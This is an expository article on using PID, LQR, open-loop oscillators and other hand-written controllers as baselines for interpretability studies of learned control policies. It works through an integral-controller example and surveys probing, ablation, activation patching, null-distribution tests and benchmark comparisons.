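# Hand-coded and analytic controllers as baselines for studying what learned policies compute

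## Learned policies, hand-coded controllers and the tools for looking inside them

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, turns what it observes and remembers into actions. In a learned policy, training sets the parameters of the rule, which is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of them. A hand-coded controller is a policy that a person, or an AI system that writes programs, writes as explicit rules, with no trained network. An analytic controller is one that an engineer derives from a mathematical model of the task. Controllers of both kinds steered machines long before neural networks did, and they still run much of industry. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used some version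 of the same three-term formula.

Anyone who has the code or equations of a hand-coded or analytic controller can say what each of its variables stands for. Nobody can say this of a learned policy at the outset because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, people design the training but not what comes out of it. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that survey covers, studies the internal activity of networks, and its findings are often claims that a network represents a particular thing. A baseline, meaning a system to compare a result with, gives such a finding a scale. A hand-coded or analytic controller can serve as a baseline if it matches the learned policy in the respects that matter. Depending on the claim, it can mark a floor (the score of a system that lacks the property) or a ceiling (the score of one that has it by construction).

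### The closed loop and the hidden state

A policy acts in a closed loop when its actions change what it observes next. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) models this as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), where the system's next state depends on its present state x, the action u and a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind. The policy computes u from the state, or from sensor readings of it, and receives the new state as input one step later. The paper uses "policy" and "feedback controller" interchangeably.

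A policy in this loop partly produces its own data, whereas the answer of a network that labels photographs has no effect on the next photograph. A good pilot's drone is rarely upside down, so recordings of good flights contain little about that state, and a network trained on them may do badly if its drone flips over. Schoellig and colleagues count this mismatch between the recorded states and those the policy reaches as a key difficulty of learning from a fixed set of recordings.

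Their tutorial includes a small learned policy that must swing up and balance a pole hinged to a cart on a track. It can push the cart left, push it right or do nothing. The network starts with no model of the physics. It tries actions, some of them at random, and gets a reward that is highest when the pole is upright and still and the cart is in the middle of the track. From these trials it learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run. After training, it swings the pole up fast and keeps it there, but its weights are not labeled with what they compute.

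The same tutorial also covers methods that use experimental data to tune the parameters of a classical controller rather than a network. These parameters are few and often have a plain meaning, because a person chose the controller's structure.

Some policies react only to the present observation, while others also carry an internal state from one time step to the next. In a recurrent neural network this is the hidden state, a list of numbers h that the network recomputes at every step from its previous value and the new observation o. A typical form is h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + U o(t) + b), where training determines W, U and b, and the action then depends on h. The hidden state is the only place such a network stores information about the past, so researchers studying what a recurrent policy has learned tend to examine it first. Barez and colleagues trace this practice back to Elman, who in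 1991 plotted the path of a small network's hidden state as it processed the successive words of a sentence. Other researchers in the 1990s sorted hidden states into a finite number of classes and described the whole network as an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them.

### Controllers without training

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control is the three-term formula from the industrial survey. Let e be the error, the difference between the desired and measured values. The action is u = k_p·e + k_i·∫e dt + k_d·de/dt. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated past error, and the third to the error's rate of change. The running sum in the second term, called the integrator, is an internal state consisting of a single number.

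The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard analytic controller. It assumes that the next state is linear in the current state and the action, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), and it minimises the sum over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalises distance from the target and effort. The lecture notes *LQR* solve the problem backwards from the last time step and find that the best action is a matrix times the state, u = Kx, with K = −(R + BᵀVB)⁻¹BᵀVA, where xᵀVx is the total penalty over the remaining steps. Over a long horizon K settles to a constant, provided the system can be stabilised at all. The notes also use a pole as their example. The linear model holds only near the upright position, so this formula cannot swing the pole up from below.

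An LQR needs the full state, which sensors rarely measure, so a Kalman filter estimates it. At each step the filter predicts the state from its previous estimate and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving the measurement more weight the less noisy it is. The filter is only an estimator, but engineers feed its output to an LQR, and the combined controller has an internal state with an exact meaning, which is the filter's current estimate of the system's state.

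The Bug rule guides a robot to a goal among obstacles without a map of them. In a common version, the robot drives along the straight line from start to goal. When it bumps into an obstacle, it follows the edge until it meets the line again at a point nearer the goal than where it bumped, then continues along the line. It only has to store the line, the distance to the goal at the last bump, and a flag for whether it is driving along the line or following an edge.

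A rhythmic gait generator makes a legged robot walk by sending each joint a repeating wave, with fixed delays between the legs. Its internal state is a phase that advances at every time step. The simplest generators are open-loop, meaning they use no sensor feedback, so a robot that falls over keeps making the same movements.

### An integral controller and its resting point

The integrator is the easiest of these internal states to follow by hand. The numbers in this example are an invented illustration. An object sits at position x on a line, and a controller should hold it at zero while a constant push d, whose size the controller has no way of measuring, acts on it:

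x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d

The controller is

u(t) = −0.5x(t) − 0.1z(t), with z(t+1) = z(t) + x(t).

In PID terms, the error is −x, the proportional gain is 0.5, the integral gain is 0.1 and there is no derivative term. The variable z is the sum of all past positions. In their lecture slides *PID Control*, Åström and Hägglund (2020) program a real integrator with the same kind of update, adding a constant times the error to the old sum. The −0.5x term is also an LQR for this plant without the push, if the cost per step is x² + 2u². V is then 2, and the formula for K gives −2/(2 + 2) = −0.5.

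With d = 0.3, and everything at zero to begin with, the loop runs as follows.

| t | x | z | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0 | −0.150 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.300 | −0.255 |
| 3 | 0.495 | 0.750 | −0.323 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 1.245 | −0.361 |
| 5 | 0.412 | 1.718 | −0.378 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 3.017 | −0.336 |

At first the push is stronger than the counter-push, and the object drifts out to almost 0.5. As the positive positions accumulate in z, the counter-push grows, and by step 10 the object is nearly back. After that, z overshoots slightly, to about 3.13, and settles.

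At a resting point, neither x nor z changes. If z(t+1) = z(t), then x = 0, which leaves u = −0.1z. If x(t+1) = x(t), then u = −d, so z = d/0.1 = 3. The loop converges to this point from any starting point because the matrix that carries x and z from one step to the next has eigenvalues 0.75 ± 0.19i. Their magnitude is about 0.77, which is less than 1, so deviations from the resting point die away. Without the z term, the object would come to rest at x = 0.6, where −0.5x alone balances the push.

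Little of this depends on the particular numbers or on the plant being linear. Åström and Murray prove that if a controller with an integral term comes to rest, the error must be zero, because otherwise the integral would keep growing, and so would the action. They assume that a resting point exists.

The value of z settles at ten times the push d, so a push of −0.2 would leave z at −2. The controller has no sensor for d, and its designer wrote no equation to estimate it, but by step 12, z divided by ten is within about 4% of d. If the push changes, z moves to ten times the new value. Åström and Hägglund remark that people sometimes call integral action "adaptive" for this reason, although the controller's parameters never change.

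### Probing, ablation and patching

We can read what z stands for from the two equations, but finding out what a network's internal activity stands for takes experiments. In probing, researchers run the system many times, record its internal activity h and a quantity of interest y, and train a simple model, usually a linear one (ŷ = Wh + b), to predict y from h. If the predictions are also accurate on new runs, the activity contains information about y that a linear rule can extract. For the example at rest, W = 0.1 and b = 0 would predict y perfectly. A more flexible probe will often score higher, but Barez and colleagues warn that its success is harder to interpret, because the probe itself may be computing the property from other signals.

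A system can contain information that it does not use. Suppose we add a second counter to the example, w(t+1) = w(t) + x(t), and leave the formula for u unchanged. A probe can extract the push from w exactly as well as from z, but w does not affect any action, and deleting it would not change the object's motion. Real networks can likewise contain information left over from earlier processing that no later stage uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses, and testing those hypotheses by intervening on the network.

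In ablation, the crudest form of intervention, the experimenter removes a component and observes how the behaviour changes. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists four values that can replace the component's own: zero, its average, a random value, and its value on some other input. The last, called resampling, disturbs the normal range of activity least. Zero may be a value that the component never takes in normal operation, and the network can then fail for that reason alone. Ablation can also remove a single direction instead of a whole component. Amnesic probing, for example, subtracts from the activation vector h its projection onto the direction w that a probe has found, which leaves h − (hᵀw/‖w‖²)w.

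If behaviour gets worse after a clean removal, the information mattered. Unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence that it didn't, because redundant copies or other pathways may preserve the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues note. In the example, suppose both counters contribute equally, u = −0.5x − 0.05z − 0.05w, and w is then held at zero. Feedback makes the remaining counter settle at 6 instead of 3, so the object still comes to rest at zero even though the controller had been using w.

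In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in some chosen respect, replaces a component's values in one run with its values from the other, lets the rest of the computation proceed and measures the change in the output. The guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends this over ablation in most situations, and stresses that the direction matters. Copying from a clean run, where the behaviour is intact, into a corrupted one tests whether the clean values are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether they are necessary. The results can differ when two components carry the same information and either is enough, because restoring one repairs the corrupted run while corrupting one leaves the clean run unharmed. Much of this method was developed on language models,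 where a run can be a single pass through a text. In a closed loop, a patch changes the action, which changes every later observation, so even swapping z between two runs of the example controller requires deciding when to patch and for how long.

All three tools work on any system with an internal state, whether or not anyone trained it. Suppose a study trains a recurrent network to hold a drone in place against the wind and finds that a linear probe recovers the wind speed from the hidden state. This result alone doesn't show that the network has learned a model of the wind, because an integrator with two gains would pass the same kind of probe in steady wind. The integrator would also pass an ablation test, because without z the object ends up in the wrong place. Barez and colleagues argue that interpretability research often lacks adequate baselines, and they suggest random directions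 in the activity, principal components, single neurons and supervised probes. These baselines all rely on the trained network, which is understandable in a survey concerned largely with language models, since nobody has a hand-written equivalent of those. Hand-written controllers do exist for many control tasks, so a study that reports that a learned policy "represents" something could run the same test on one of them and compare the scores.

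## What a baseline has to be matched on

An integrator with two gains can pass the same wind-speed probe as a trained recurrent network. The meaning of this result depends on what the two systems have in common. They do the same task, but the integrator is far smaller, nobody trained it, and it may fly the drone quite differently. Any of these differences could raise or lower a probe score on its own. A good baseline therefore shares as much as possible with the learned policy and lacks only the feature that the researchers credit with the result.

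### Which explanation each baseline tests

A researcher has to rule out at least five more mundane explanations before attributing a wind-speed probe's success to what the drone policy learned about wind, and no single baseline covers them all.

| Baseline | What it shares with the learned policy | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network: same architecture, random weights | Architecture and inputs | The architecture alone makes wind speed readable |
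| Shuffled labels: same activity, with the wind speeds reassigned at random among the runs | Hidden activity and probe | The probe is flexible enough to fit anything |
| Raw input: the same probe on the observations instead of the hidden state | Data | Wind speed was already readable in the observations |
| Hand-coded or analytic controller | Task and, ideally, behaviour | Any system that does the task would show it |
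| Distilled copy: a network trained to imitate a known controller | Architecture, gradient training and, roughly, the controller's behaviour | Gradient training produces it, whatever the reward |

When a baseline scores as high as the learned policy, the explanation it tests is sufficient. A lower score rules out that explanation but leaves the other four open. In *Why2Speak* (2026), for instance, a probe seemed able to predict a language model's decision from the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning, but text-only baselines accounted for much of this signal. Over the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe did no better than those baselines.

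The last row separates the reward from the training method. *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning* (Codol, 2025) makes a related comparison in motor control, between supervised learning, where a network learns from given answers, and learning from reward. The result is in the title. A study with only reward-trained networks could not have attributed the brain-like dynamics to the reward.

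### Floors and ceilings

The same analytic controller can supply a floor for one measure and a ceiling for another. Suppose a study measures the complexity of a learned policy's memory by counting the dimensions its hidden activity occupies. The integral controller from the example does the task with one stored number, so its score of 1 is a floor, and the task does not explain any additional dimensions in the network.

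The same controller gives an upper bound on decodability, provided that the probed quantity is one of its own variables. A linear probe for z should score 1, because z is a variable in the code. If the probe scores only 0.8 on a variable that the controller stores, there is a problem with the probe, the amount of data or the timing of the recordings, and 0.8 may be the best score the method can give for a network too.

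The push d is not one of the controller's variables, so the controller's score doesn't set a ceiling on how accurately d can be decoded from other policies. The probe that works at rest, which divides z by ten, gives 0.03 at step 2, when the push is 0.3. A policy that stored its last action and observation could compute the push exactly after one step, as x(1) − x(0) − u(0). In gusty wind, a trained network might well score higher than the controller on this measure.

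### Matching by size

A PID law has three gains, while even a small recurrent network has hundreds of weights. Size affects probing because a probe can fit almost any set of recordings if it reads from as many units as there are runs. An engineer can bring a controller up to a network's size by padding it, writing it into a network's weights or distilling it, but each method changes what is being compared.

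Padding means adding units that have no effect on the action. If their values are constant, they add no information for the probe, and the match is only nominal. If they compute random functions of the observations, as the units of an untrained network do, the probe has more features to use. But the baseline is then a competent three-number law with an untrained network attached, and any score above the bare law's comes from the padding.

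Infinitely many weight settings of a full-sized network can implement the same controller, so anyone who writes the controller in by hand has to choose among them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this for networks with two linear layers, ŷ = W₂W₁x, whose hidden activity is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity but leaves every output the same. The integral controller could be written into such a network as two units holding x and z, or as two units holding x + z and x − z, with u = −0.3(x + z) − 0.2(x − z). In the second version, neither unit is the integrator. Braun and colleagues also found weights that solved their task perfectly while the hidden activity for the various inputs, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

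Weights can also carry inputs that the task doesn't need into the hidden layer, as long as the next layer cancels or ignores them. A probe might find the drone's battery level in a hand-set network only because whoever set the weights let it through. The analysis by Braun and colleagues suggests a less arbitrary choice, which is to use the solutions with the smallest weights. These carry nothing irrelevant, and the data alone determine how similar their hidden states are to one another. A network also needs this kind of task-specific activity to tolerate noise in its weights, but not to tolerate noisy inputs or generalise well.

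In distillation, an engineer records what a known controller does in many states and trains a network to produce the same actions. Schoellig and colleagues list this among the main methods of learning-based control, typically with a model predictive controller as the teacher, which solves an optimisation problem over the next several steps each time it acts. In *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025) bound the network's imitation error using a limit on how steeply its output can change with its input. They use the bound to design training data that keeps the error within a chosen tolerance.

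A copy that acts like its teacher can be very different inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that uses networks that draw pictures instead of controllers. The teacher was a small network that draws a skull by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred it over many generations by picking the images they liked. The researchers took the same architecture with fresh random weights and trained it by gradient descent until it drew an effectively identical skull. Because the networks' only inputs are pixel positions, the researchers could show everything each hidden unit does as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and changing single weights could open the mouth or close an eye. In the copy, symmetry appeared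 only at the output, after twelve layers of disorderly patterns, and changing any weight distorted the picture without changing any meaningful feature.

The disorder in the copy remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at principal components and at changes along random directions in weight space. This is evidence against the possibility that the copy contains the same features in rotated form, spread over many units. They show only a handful of images, and calling a pattern disorderly is partly a judgement by eye, but the two networks match very closely in architecture and output.

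The match is looser with language models. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, with DistilGPT2, a copy with 82 million parameters and half the layers, on continuing a sequence of numbers. The copy relied more heavily on fewer components and had no counterpart to a GPT-2 attention head that attends to earlier mentions of repeated items. Its average margin between the scores of the right and wrong continuations was also smaller, at 3.75 against 6.12 for GPT-2. Some of the internal difference may therefore come from the copy's smaller size or its imperfect match to GPT-2's behaviour. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a training term that aligns the student's internal components with the teacher's. An engineer could do the same with z, but the result would no longer show what gradient training produces without such a term.

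The choice of teacher also affects the training data. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, note that scripted controllers make it hard to reproduce some well-known oddities of networks trained on human demonstrations, such as performance that keeps rising as the network overfits. This is partly because scripts and people behave differently. When they wrote scripts that mimic key properties of human demonstrations, many of the oddities came back. A policy trained to imitate an ordinary script therefore matches one that learned from people in the kind of training but not in the kind of data.

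### Matching by behaviour

Two policies can earn the same average return and behave nothing alike. A drone that always passes a mast on the left and one that always passes it on the right may take equally long, and a reward based on time won't tell them apart. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, instead compares whole trajectories, meaning complete records of observations and actions. The measure is the total variation distance between the two distributions of trajectories,

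TV(P, Q) = sup_B |P(B) − Q(B)|,

which is the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any event B. The event "passes on the left" has probability 1 for one drone and 0 for the other, so their distance is 1, the maximum. Yu proves that this distance equals the largest gap in average score that any scoring rule with values between 0 and 1 could find. At distance zero, no reward, safety statistic or other measurement of the trajectories can distinguish the policies.

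Small differences between two policies can accumulate over a run. If their action probabilities differ by at most ε in every situation that either policy can reach, the distance after T steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.10 for 100 steps and 0.63 for 1,000.

For deterministic controllers with continuous actions, total variation is too strict to be useful. If we change the gain in the example from 0.5 to 0.5001, the two trajectories soon differ by an amount too small to see, yet the total variation distance between them is 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that learning such a policy to within a small total variation distance is not feasible. A practical matching criterion has to state a tolerance instead, for example that the two positions stay within 0.01 of each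 other for 200 steps, over a listed range of starting points and pushes.

That tolerance has to hold in the closed loop. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a copy with a small error on the teacher's recordings can have a much larger one when it acts, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the system is stable and both teacher and copy are smooth and deterministic. In their simulation of such a case, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies. The theorem assumes that the learner has only the teacher's recordings and doesn't know the dynamics. Someone who distils their own controller in their own simulator is better off, since they can compute the right action in any state the copy strays into and add it to the training data.

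Researchers can also work in the opposite direction and fit a program to the policy. *RevengeBench* (2026) had twelve language models try this on hidden game-playing policies, which the models could watch and test against opponents they designed. The score is the fraction of the distance between a random policy's actions and the hidden policy's actions that the submitted program closes. Researchers could use the same score to report how closely a hand-coded baseline matches a learned policy.

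Sometimes no hand-coded controller performs nearly as well as a trained policy. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), a Bug rule that was always told correctly whether to turn left or right at a wall scored 46% on a measure that rewards short paths, considerably less than the trained agent. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues let AI coding agents choose how to control simulated robots, and in a soccer task only trained policies won. If the internal states of a hand-coded controller and a far more skilled trained policy differ, the gap in skill could explain the difference as well as the training could.

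Feeding both systems the same recorded observations makes their inputs equal, but the baseline's actions then no longer affect what it observes. Suppose the recordings come from a policy that computes the push d after one step and then cancels it, u(t) = −0.5x(t) − d. The recorded positions add up to only 2d, so for a push of 0.3 the baseline's integrator settles at 0.6, whereas in its own runs it would settle at 3. A probe trained on the baseline's own runs would then estimate the push as 0.06 instead of 0.3.

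### The same actions from a different memory

Even a perfect match in behaviour leaves the inside open, as the example controller shows. Subtracting u(t−1) = −0.5x(t−1) − 0.1z(t−1) from u(t) = −0.5x(t) − 0.1z(t), and using z(t) − z(t−1) = x(t−1), gives

u(t) = u(t−1) − 0.5(x(t) − x(t−1)) − 0.1x(t−1).

This controller stores its last action and last observation instead of z. If both start at zero, it acts exactly as the original does from z = 0. At step 3 of the earlier run, for example, it computes −0.255 − 0.5(0.495 − 0.450) − 0.1(0.450) = −0.323, the value in the table.

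A probe for z gives the same result on both versions, because z(t) = −10u(t−1) − 4x(t−1) is a linear function of what the rewritten controller stores. A probe for the latest gust gives different results, even though the two controllers fly identically and neither was designed to measure gusts. Suppose the gust changes independently at random at every step. In the original controller, the current observation x(t) alone predicts 62% of the variance in the latest gust, and adding z raises this to 64%. In the rewritten controller, the figure is 100%, because the latest gust equals x(t) − x(t−1) − u(t−1).

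The two versions also respond differently to ablation. Under a constant push of 0.3, the object comes to rest at 0.6 when z is held at zero in the original, and at 3 when the stored action is held at zero in the rewritten version. A researcher measuring how much the policy "depends on its memory" would get answers that differ by a factor of five between the two versions.

The two controllers are also equivalent only under certain conditions. If the motor cannot push harder than 0.35, and the rewritten controller stores the action the motor delivered, the two act alike for the first ten steps and then diverge. In the original, z keeps growing while the motor is at its limit, and the object overshoots zero by about 0.12, compared with 0.01 in the rewritten version.

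Yu proves that two different controllers can behave identically in every environment with the same observations and actions. One predicts a future and then picks an action to go with it, while the other picks an action directly, with the same overall probabilities. If the first predicts an open gap 70% of the time and flies right in 90% of those cases and in 20% of the rest, a direct policy that flies right 69% of the time produces the same trajectories without making a prediction.

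*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains the general point in terms of information. Two systems that preserve the same information about their input can both support any task that depends on that input. Agreement on one task doesn't show that they preserve the same information, because each may have discarded different details that the task doesn't need. The push from the latest gust is one such detail here, since the controller can choose the right action without separating it out.

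### Testing against a family of random networks

A gap between two scores can also be due to chance, since untrained networks differ from one another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating interpretability findings as statistical hypothesis tests. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. The equivalent in AI is a method that produces a plausible explanation for a network with random weights.

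The test begins with a null family, a set of systems that keep the network's architecture but disrupt the mechanism in question. Its members might have entirely random weights, random weights in some blocks only, or randomly rotated activity. The researcher also chooses a test statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the probe's accuracy on new data. The same analysis then runs on the trained network, giving T_obs, and on B members of the family, and the p-value is

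p = (1 + number of null scores at or above T_obs) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the trained network as one more draw. If the network were no different from the other draws, it would be equally likely to have any rank, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

Suppose a probe explains 90% of the variance in wind speed from a trained policy's hidden state, and twenty untrained copies of the policy all score lower. Then p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of the twenty had scored 91%, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095, and the finding would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. With twenty copies, p can't be lower than 1/21, however far the trained policy outscores them.

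The paper applies the test to language models, with 100 random versions in each experiment. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but at no layer did they do significantly better than on the random versions. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only at the middle layers. A third experiment tested probes for the latitude and longitude of place names in a small model, Pythia-160m. Its random versions kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words at the input) and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model did clearly better than that in its final layers, but a comparison with guessing would have credited those layers with the whole score.

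*Dead Salmons* calls passing this test a low bar, and it is even lower for a learned policy because randomised networks can't fly a drone. If a policy beats all of them, training made the wind readable from its internal state, but perhaps the same would be true of any controller that holds position in wind. A hand-coded controller can settle this because it is competent without having been trained.

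A single hand-coded controller doesn't provide a null distribution, so the smallest possible p-value is one half. Researchers could draw the gains at random from all those that keep the object stable, but every draw would contain the same integrator, so a hundred of them would be little better than one. They could instead collect programs from many people, but the p-value would then depend on whom they asked. *Dead Salmons* includes "task-preserving controls" in its list of possible nulls, but its experiments use randomised networks. Without an agreed way to sample competent controllers, a hand-coded one works as a counterexample. If it does the task without some property, the task doesn't require that property. Finding the property in it doesn't show that the task requires it, because other competent controllers may lack it.

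## Performance comparisons: how well untrained rules do the same task

The easiest way to compare a learned policy with a hand-coded controller is by score. If a rule with no memory, planning or feedback earns as much reward as a trained network, the network's score alone is not evidence that it has those abilities. It may still have them, because training can produce a network that remembers things it doesn't need for the task.

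Suppose the object on a line from the earlier example starts anywhere between −1 and 1, nothing pushes it, and a controller passes if the object is within 0.1 of zero after 50 steps. The memoryless rule u = −0.5x and the integral controller both always pass, so a policy can score perfectly with or without memory. Under a constant push of 0.3, the integral controller still passes, but the memoryless rule leaves the object at 0.6. If the push is 0.3 in every test, however, the rule u = −0.5x − 0.3 also passes, because its constant term cancels the push. This rule fails only if the push changes. With a push of −0.3, for instance, it leaves the object at −1.2.

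Many of the rules in these comparisons are "untrained" only in a loose sense, because a person or a program chose their form but a search procedure often tuned their numbers. This matters little for the inference, which depends on what the rule lacks, and anyone can check that in the code. A bigger gap in the argument is that training may be unlikely to find a memoryless solution even if one exists. If training on some task nearly always produced networks that use memory, a trained network's success would still be some evidence of memory. Comparing scores can't tell us how often training produces such networks.

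### Linear policies and open-loop oscillators

Two earlier studies established this kind of comparison on simulated robots that must move forward as fast as possible. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained two simple policies on six such tasks in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*. The linear policy multiplies the observation by a matrix and adds a constant. The radial-basis policy first passes the observation through a set of sine functions with fixed random weights, then multiplies the result by a matrix and adds a constant. Neither policy has an internal state, and the linear policy has no hidden layer.

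The researchers compared a linear policy and a radial-basis policy with published scores for a multi-layer network. The linear policy scored 5,234 on the two-legged walker, against 5,594 for the network, and 6,440 against 6,482 on the humanoid. Its largest shortfall was 14%, on the cheetah, and it beat the network on the swimmer by 366 to 131. The radial-basis policy beat the network on every task except the ant, but on only three of the six tasks when it acted with the random noise used in training. Gradient training set the weights of both policies, so they show how simple a policy can be, not how little training it needs. The results show that a good score on these tasks is not evidence that a network's hidden layers are useful.

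The scores also depended on an easy test. Every run started near the same posture, and if a small push disrupted the walker's gait, it fell over and could not get up. Rajeswaran and colleagues then made the tasks harder, for example by starting some runs with the robot lying on the ground. On the walker, the linear policy learned to stand up and move forward, but less efficiently than the other policies. A radial-basis policy with 500 features scored best, ahead of the network.

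Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, took away the observations as well. In their controller, a version of the rhythmic gait generator, joint i follows the wave

q_i(t) = a_i·sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i,

where the phase θ_i advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not, which lets a leg swing and push at different rates. A search program tuned the amplitudes, offsets, delays and speeds, which usually came to a dozen or so numbers. The comparison was with several algorithms for reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from reward. Soft actor-critic (SAC) was the strongest of them overall.

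| Task | SAC | Oscillators | Oscillators, three times the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| Cheetah | 10,538 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

The oscillators beat SAC only on the swimmer, so they can't account for SAC's scores on the other four robots. But they did beat proximal policy optimization (PPO), another widely used algorithm, on the ant and the cheetah, where PPO reached only 796 and 1,770. Since the oscillators scored higher without using any sensors, PPO's scores aren't evidence that its networks were using their sensors to walk. Each joint does have a small feedback controller that measures the joint's position in order to follow the wave, but Raffin and colleagues count it as part of the robot.

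The researchers also broke one of the sensors. This did not affect the oscillators, which don't use it, but SAC's performance dropped quickly. When they retrained SAC with noise on that sensor, the new policy learned to ignore it and still did well. The original SAC policy therefore depended on a sensor that the task did not require.

Random pushes of 5 newtons lowered the oscillators' scores. In simulation, SAC was faster than the oscillators, at 0.81 metres per second against 0.55. On a real four-legged robot, the oscillators reached 0.36 metres per second, against 0.04 for SAC, whose rapidly changing commands did not suit the hardware.

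### Controllers written by coding agents

Coding agents, language models that write, run and debug programs, can now produce such baselines in an hour. Weng (2026) calls this heuristic learning in *Learning Beyond Gradients*. The agent edits a program in response to rewards, logs or videos, without backpropagation. Agents that can read the simulator's source code have written programs that match or beat reinforcement learning on a range of benchmarks, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues found in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026).

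*ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the written controllers more strictly. Its benchmark has 44 tasks on 13 plants (systems to be controlled), ranging from a pendulum to a line of 20 vehicles and three walking robots. In each of 330 sessions, one of three Claude models had an hour to write a single Python file that turns measurements into actions, without neural networks or gradient-based learning. A separate program graded the file on starting conditions the model had not seen, and in most tasks the controller had to meet the requirement in at least 90% of them.

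On the walking robots, the parity tasks required a controller to cover a set distance and earn at least 90% of a trained policy's average return. The trained policies were trained with SAC for the humanoid and with TD3, a related algorithm, for the other two robots.

| Robot | Return of trained policy | Best return of a written controller | Sessions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,532 | 3,450 | 1 of 9 |
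| Walker | 4,701 | 5,265 | 3 of 9 |
| Humanoid | 5,579 | 6,315 | 3 of 9 |

A written controller can match the trained policy on all three robots, but most sessions failed to produce one. The humanoid comparison is a little uneven, because the trained policy never covered the required 15 metres and earned its return at a lower speed.

The successful programs are short enough to read. On the hopper and in the two best walker sessions, the agent wrote a linear law on the robot's state plus a gait clock, and found the gains with its own search program. The humanoid controllers are textbook designs. One is SIMBICON, a 2007 method that steps through a short cycle of target poses and shifts the swinging leg to keep the body balanced. The other two choose where to put the foot from the body's position and speed. None of these programs compares alternative sequences of future actions, so a return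 at this level is not evidence that a learned policy plans. The agents wrote planners for these robots 14 times, but every one exceeded the grading time limit because simulating a robot inside the control loop is slow, so we don't know how well the planners would have walked.

Wei and colleagues then took every controller that had passed a parity task and tested it with a 20% heavier torso, 30% less friction, 20% weaker motors or 10% stronger gravity. They also pushed the humanoid with a force of 75 newtons. The best hopper and walker controllers failed in every run under every change. The best humanoid controller succeeded in 6% of runs with the heavier torso and in none under the other changes. All three humanoid controllers in the table failed every run with weaker motors.

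This is probably because the parity tasks rewarded only speed and return on the standard robot. A search over gains keeps whichever gains score highest there, even if the resulting gait has no margin for error. A slower SIMBICON walker, with 69% of the trained policy's return, survived all four changes. The trained policies were also brittle, having learned only on the standard robots. The humanoid policy, for example, passed only 62.5% of its runs with weaker motors.

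The sessions produced robust controllers when the task required robustness. One humanoid task required travelling 8 metres, earning a return of at least 5,020 and surviving five perturbations. Two of nine sessions passed, both using SIMBICON, with returns of 6,027 and 5,624. In the later runs on altered robots, each controller stayed upright and moved forward in at least 94% of cases under every change, including the weaker motors and the push. A version of SAC trained with randomised physics and pushes failed the five-perturbation task. The ordinary SAC policy passes, but only because the researchers had picked perturbations it survives.

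With pushes of 100 newtons, the result reversed, and the learned policy did better than the hand-coded controllers. A SAC policy trained on randomised physics, pushes, sensor noise and delays passed in 95% of runs. All nine coding sessions failed, and the best controller, again a SIMBICON walker, passed in 67.5%.

Results obtained under a one-hour limit are weak evidence that surviving the larger push takes something only training provides. On two other humanoid tasks, the agents passed more often when they could start from a controller that had passed an easier version. The pass rate rose from 4 of 9 sessions to 7 of 8 on one task, and from 2 of 10 to 7 of 9 on the other. How well a hand-coded baseline performs depends on how much work went into it, so a researcher who builds one quickly will tend to overrate the learned policy.

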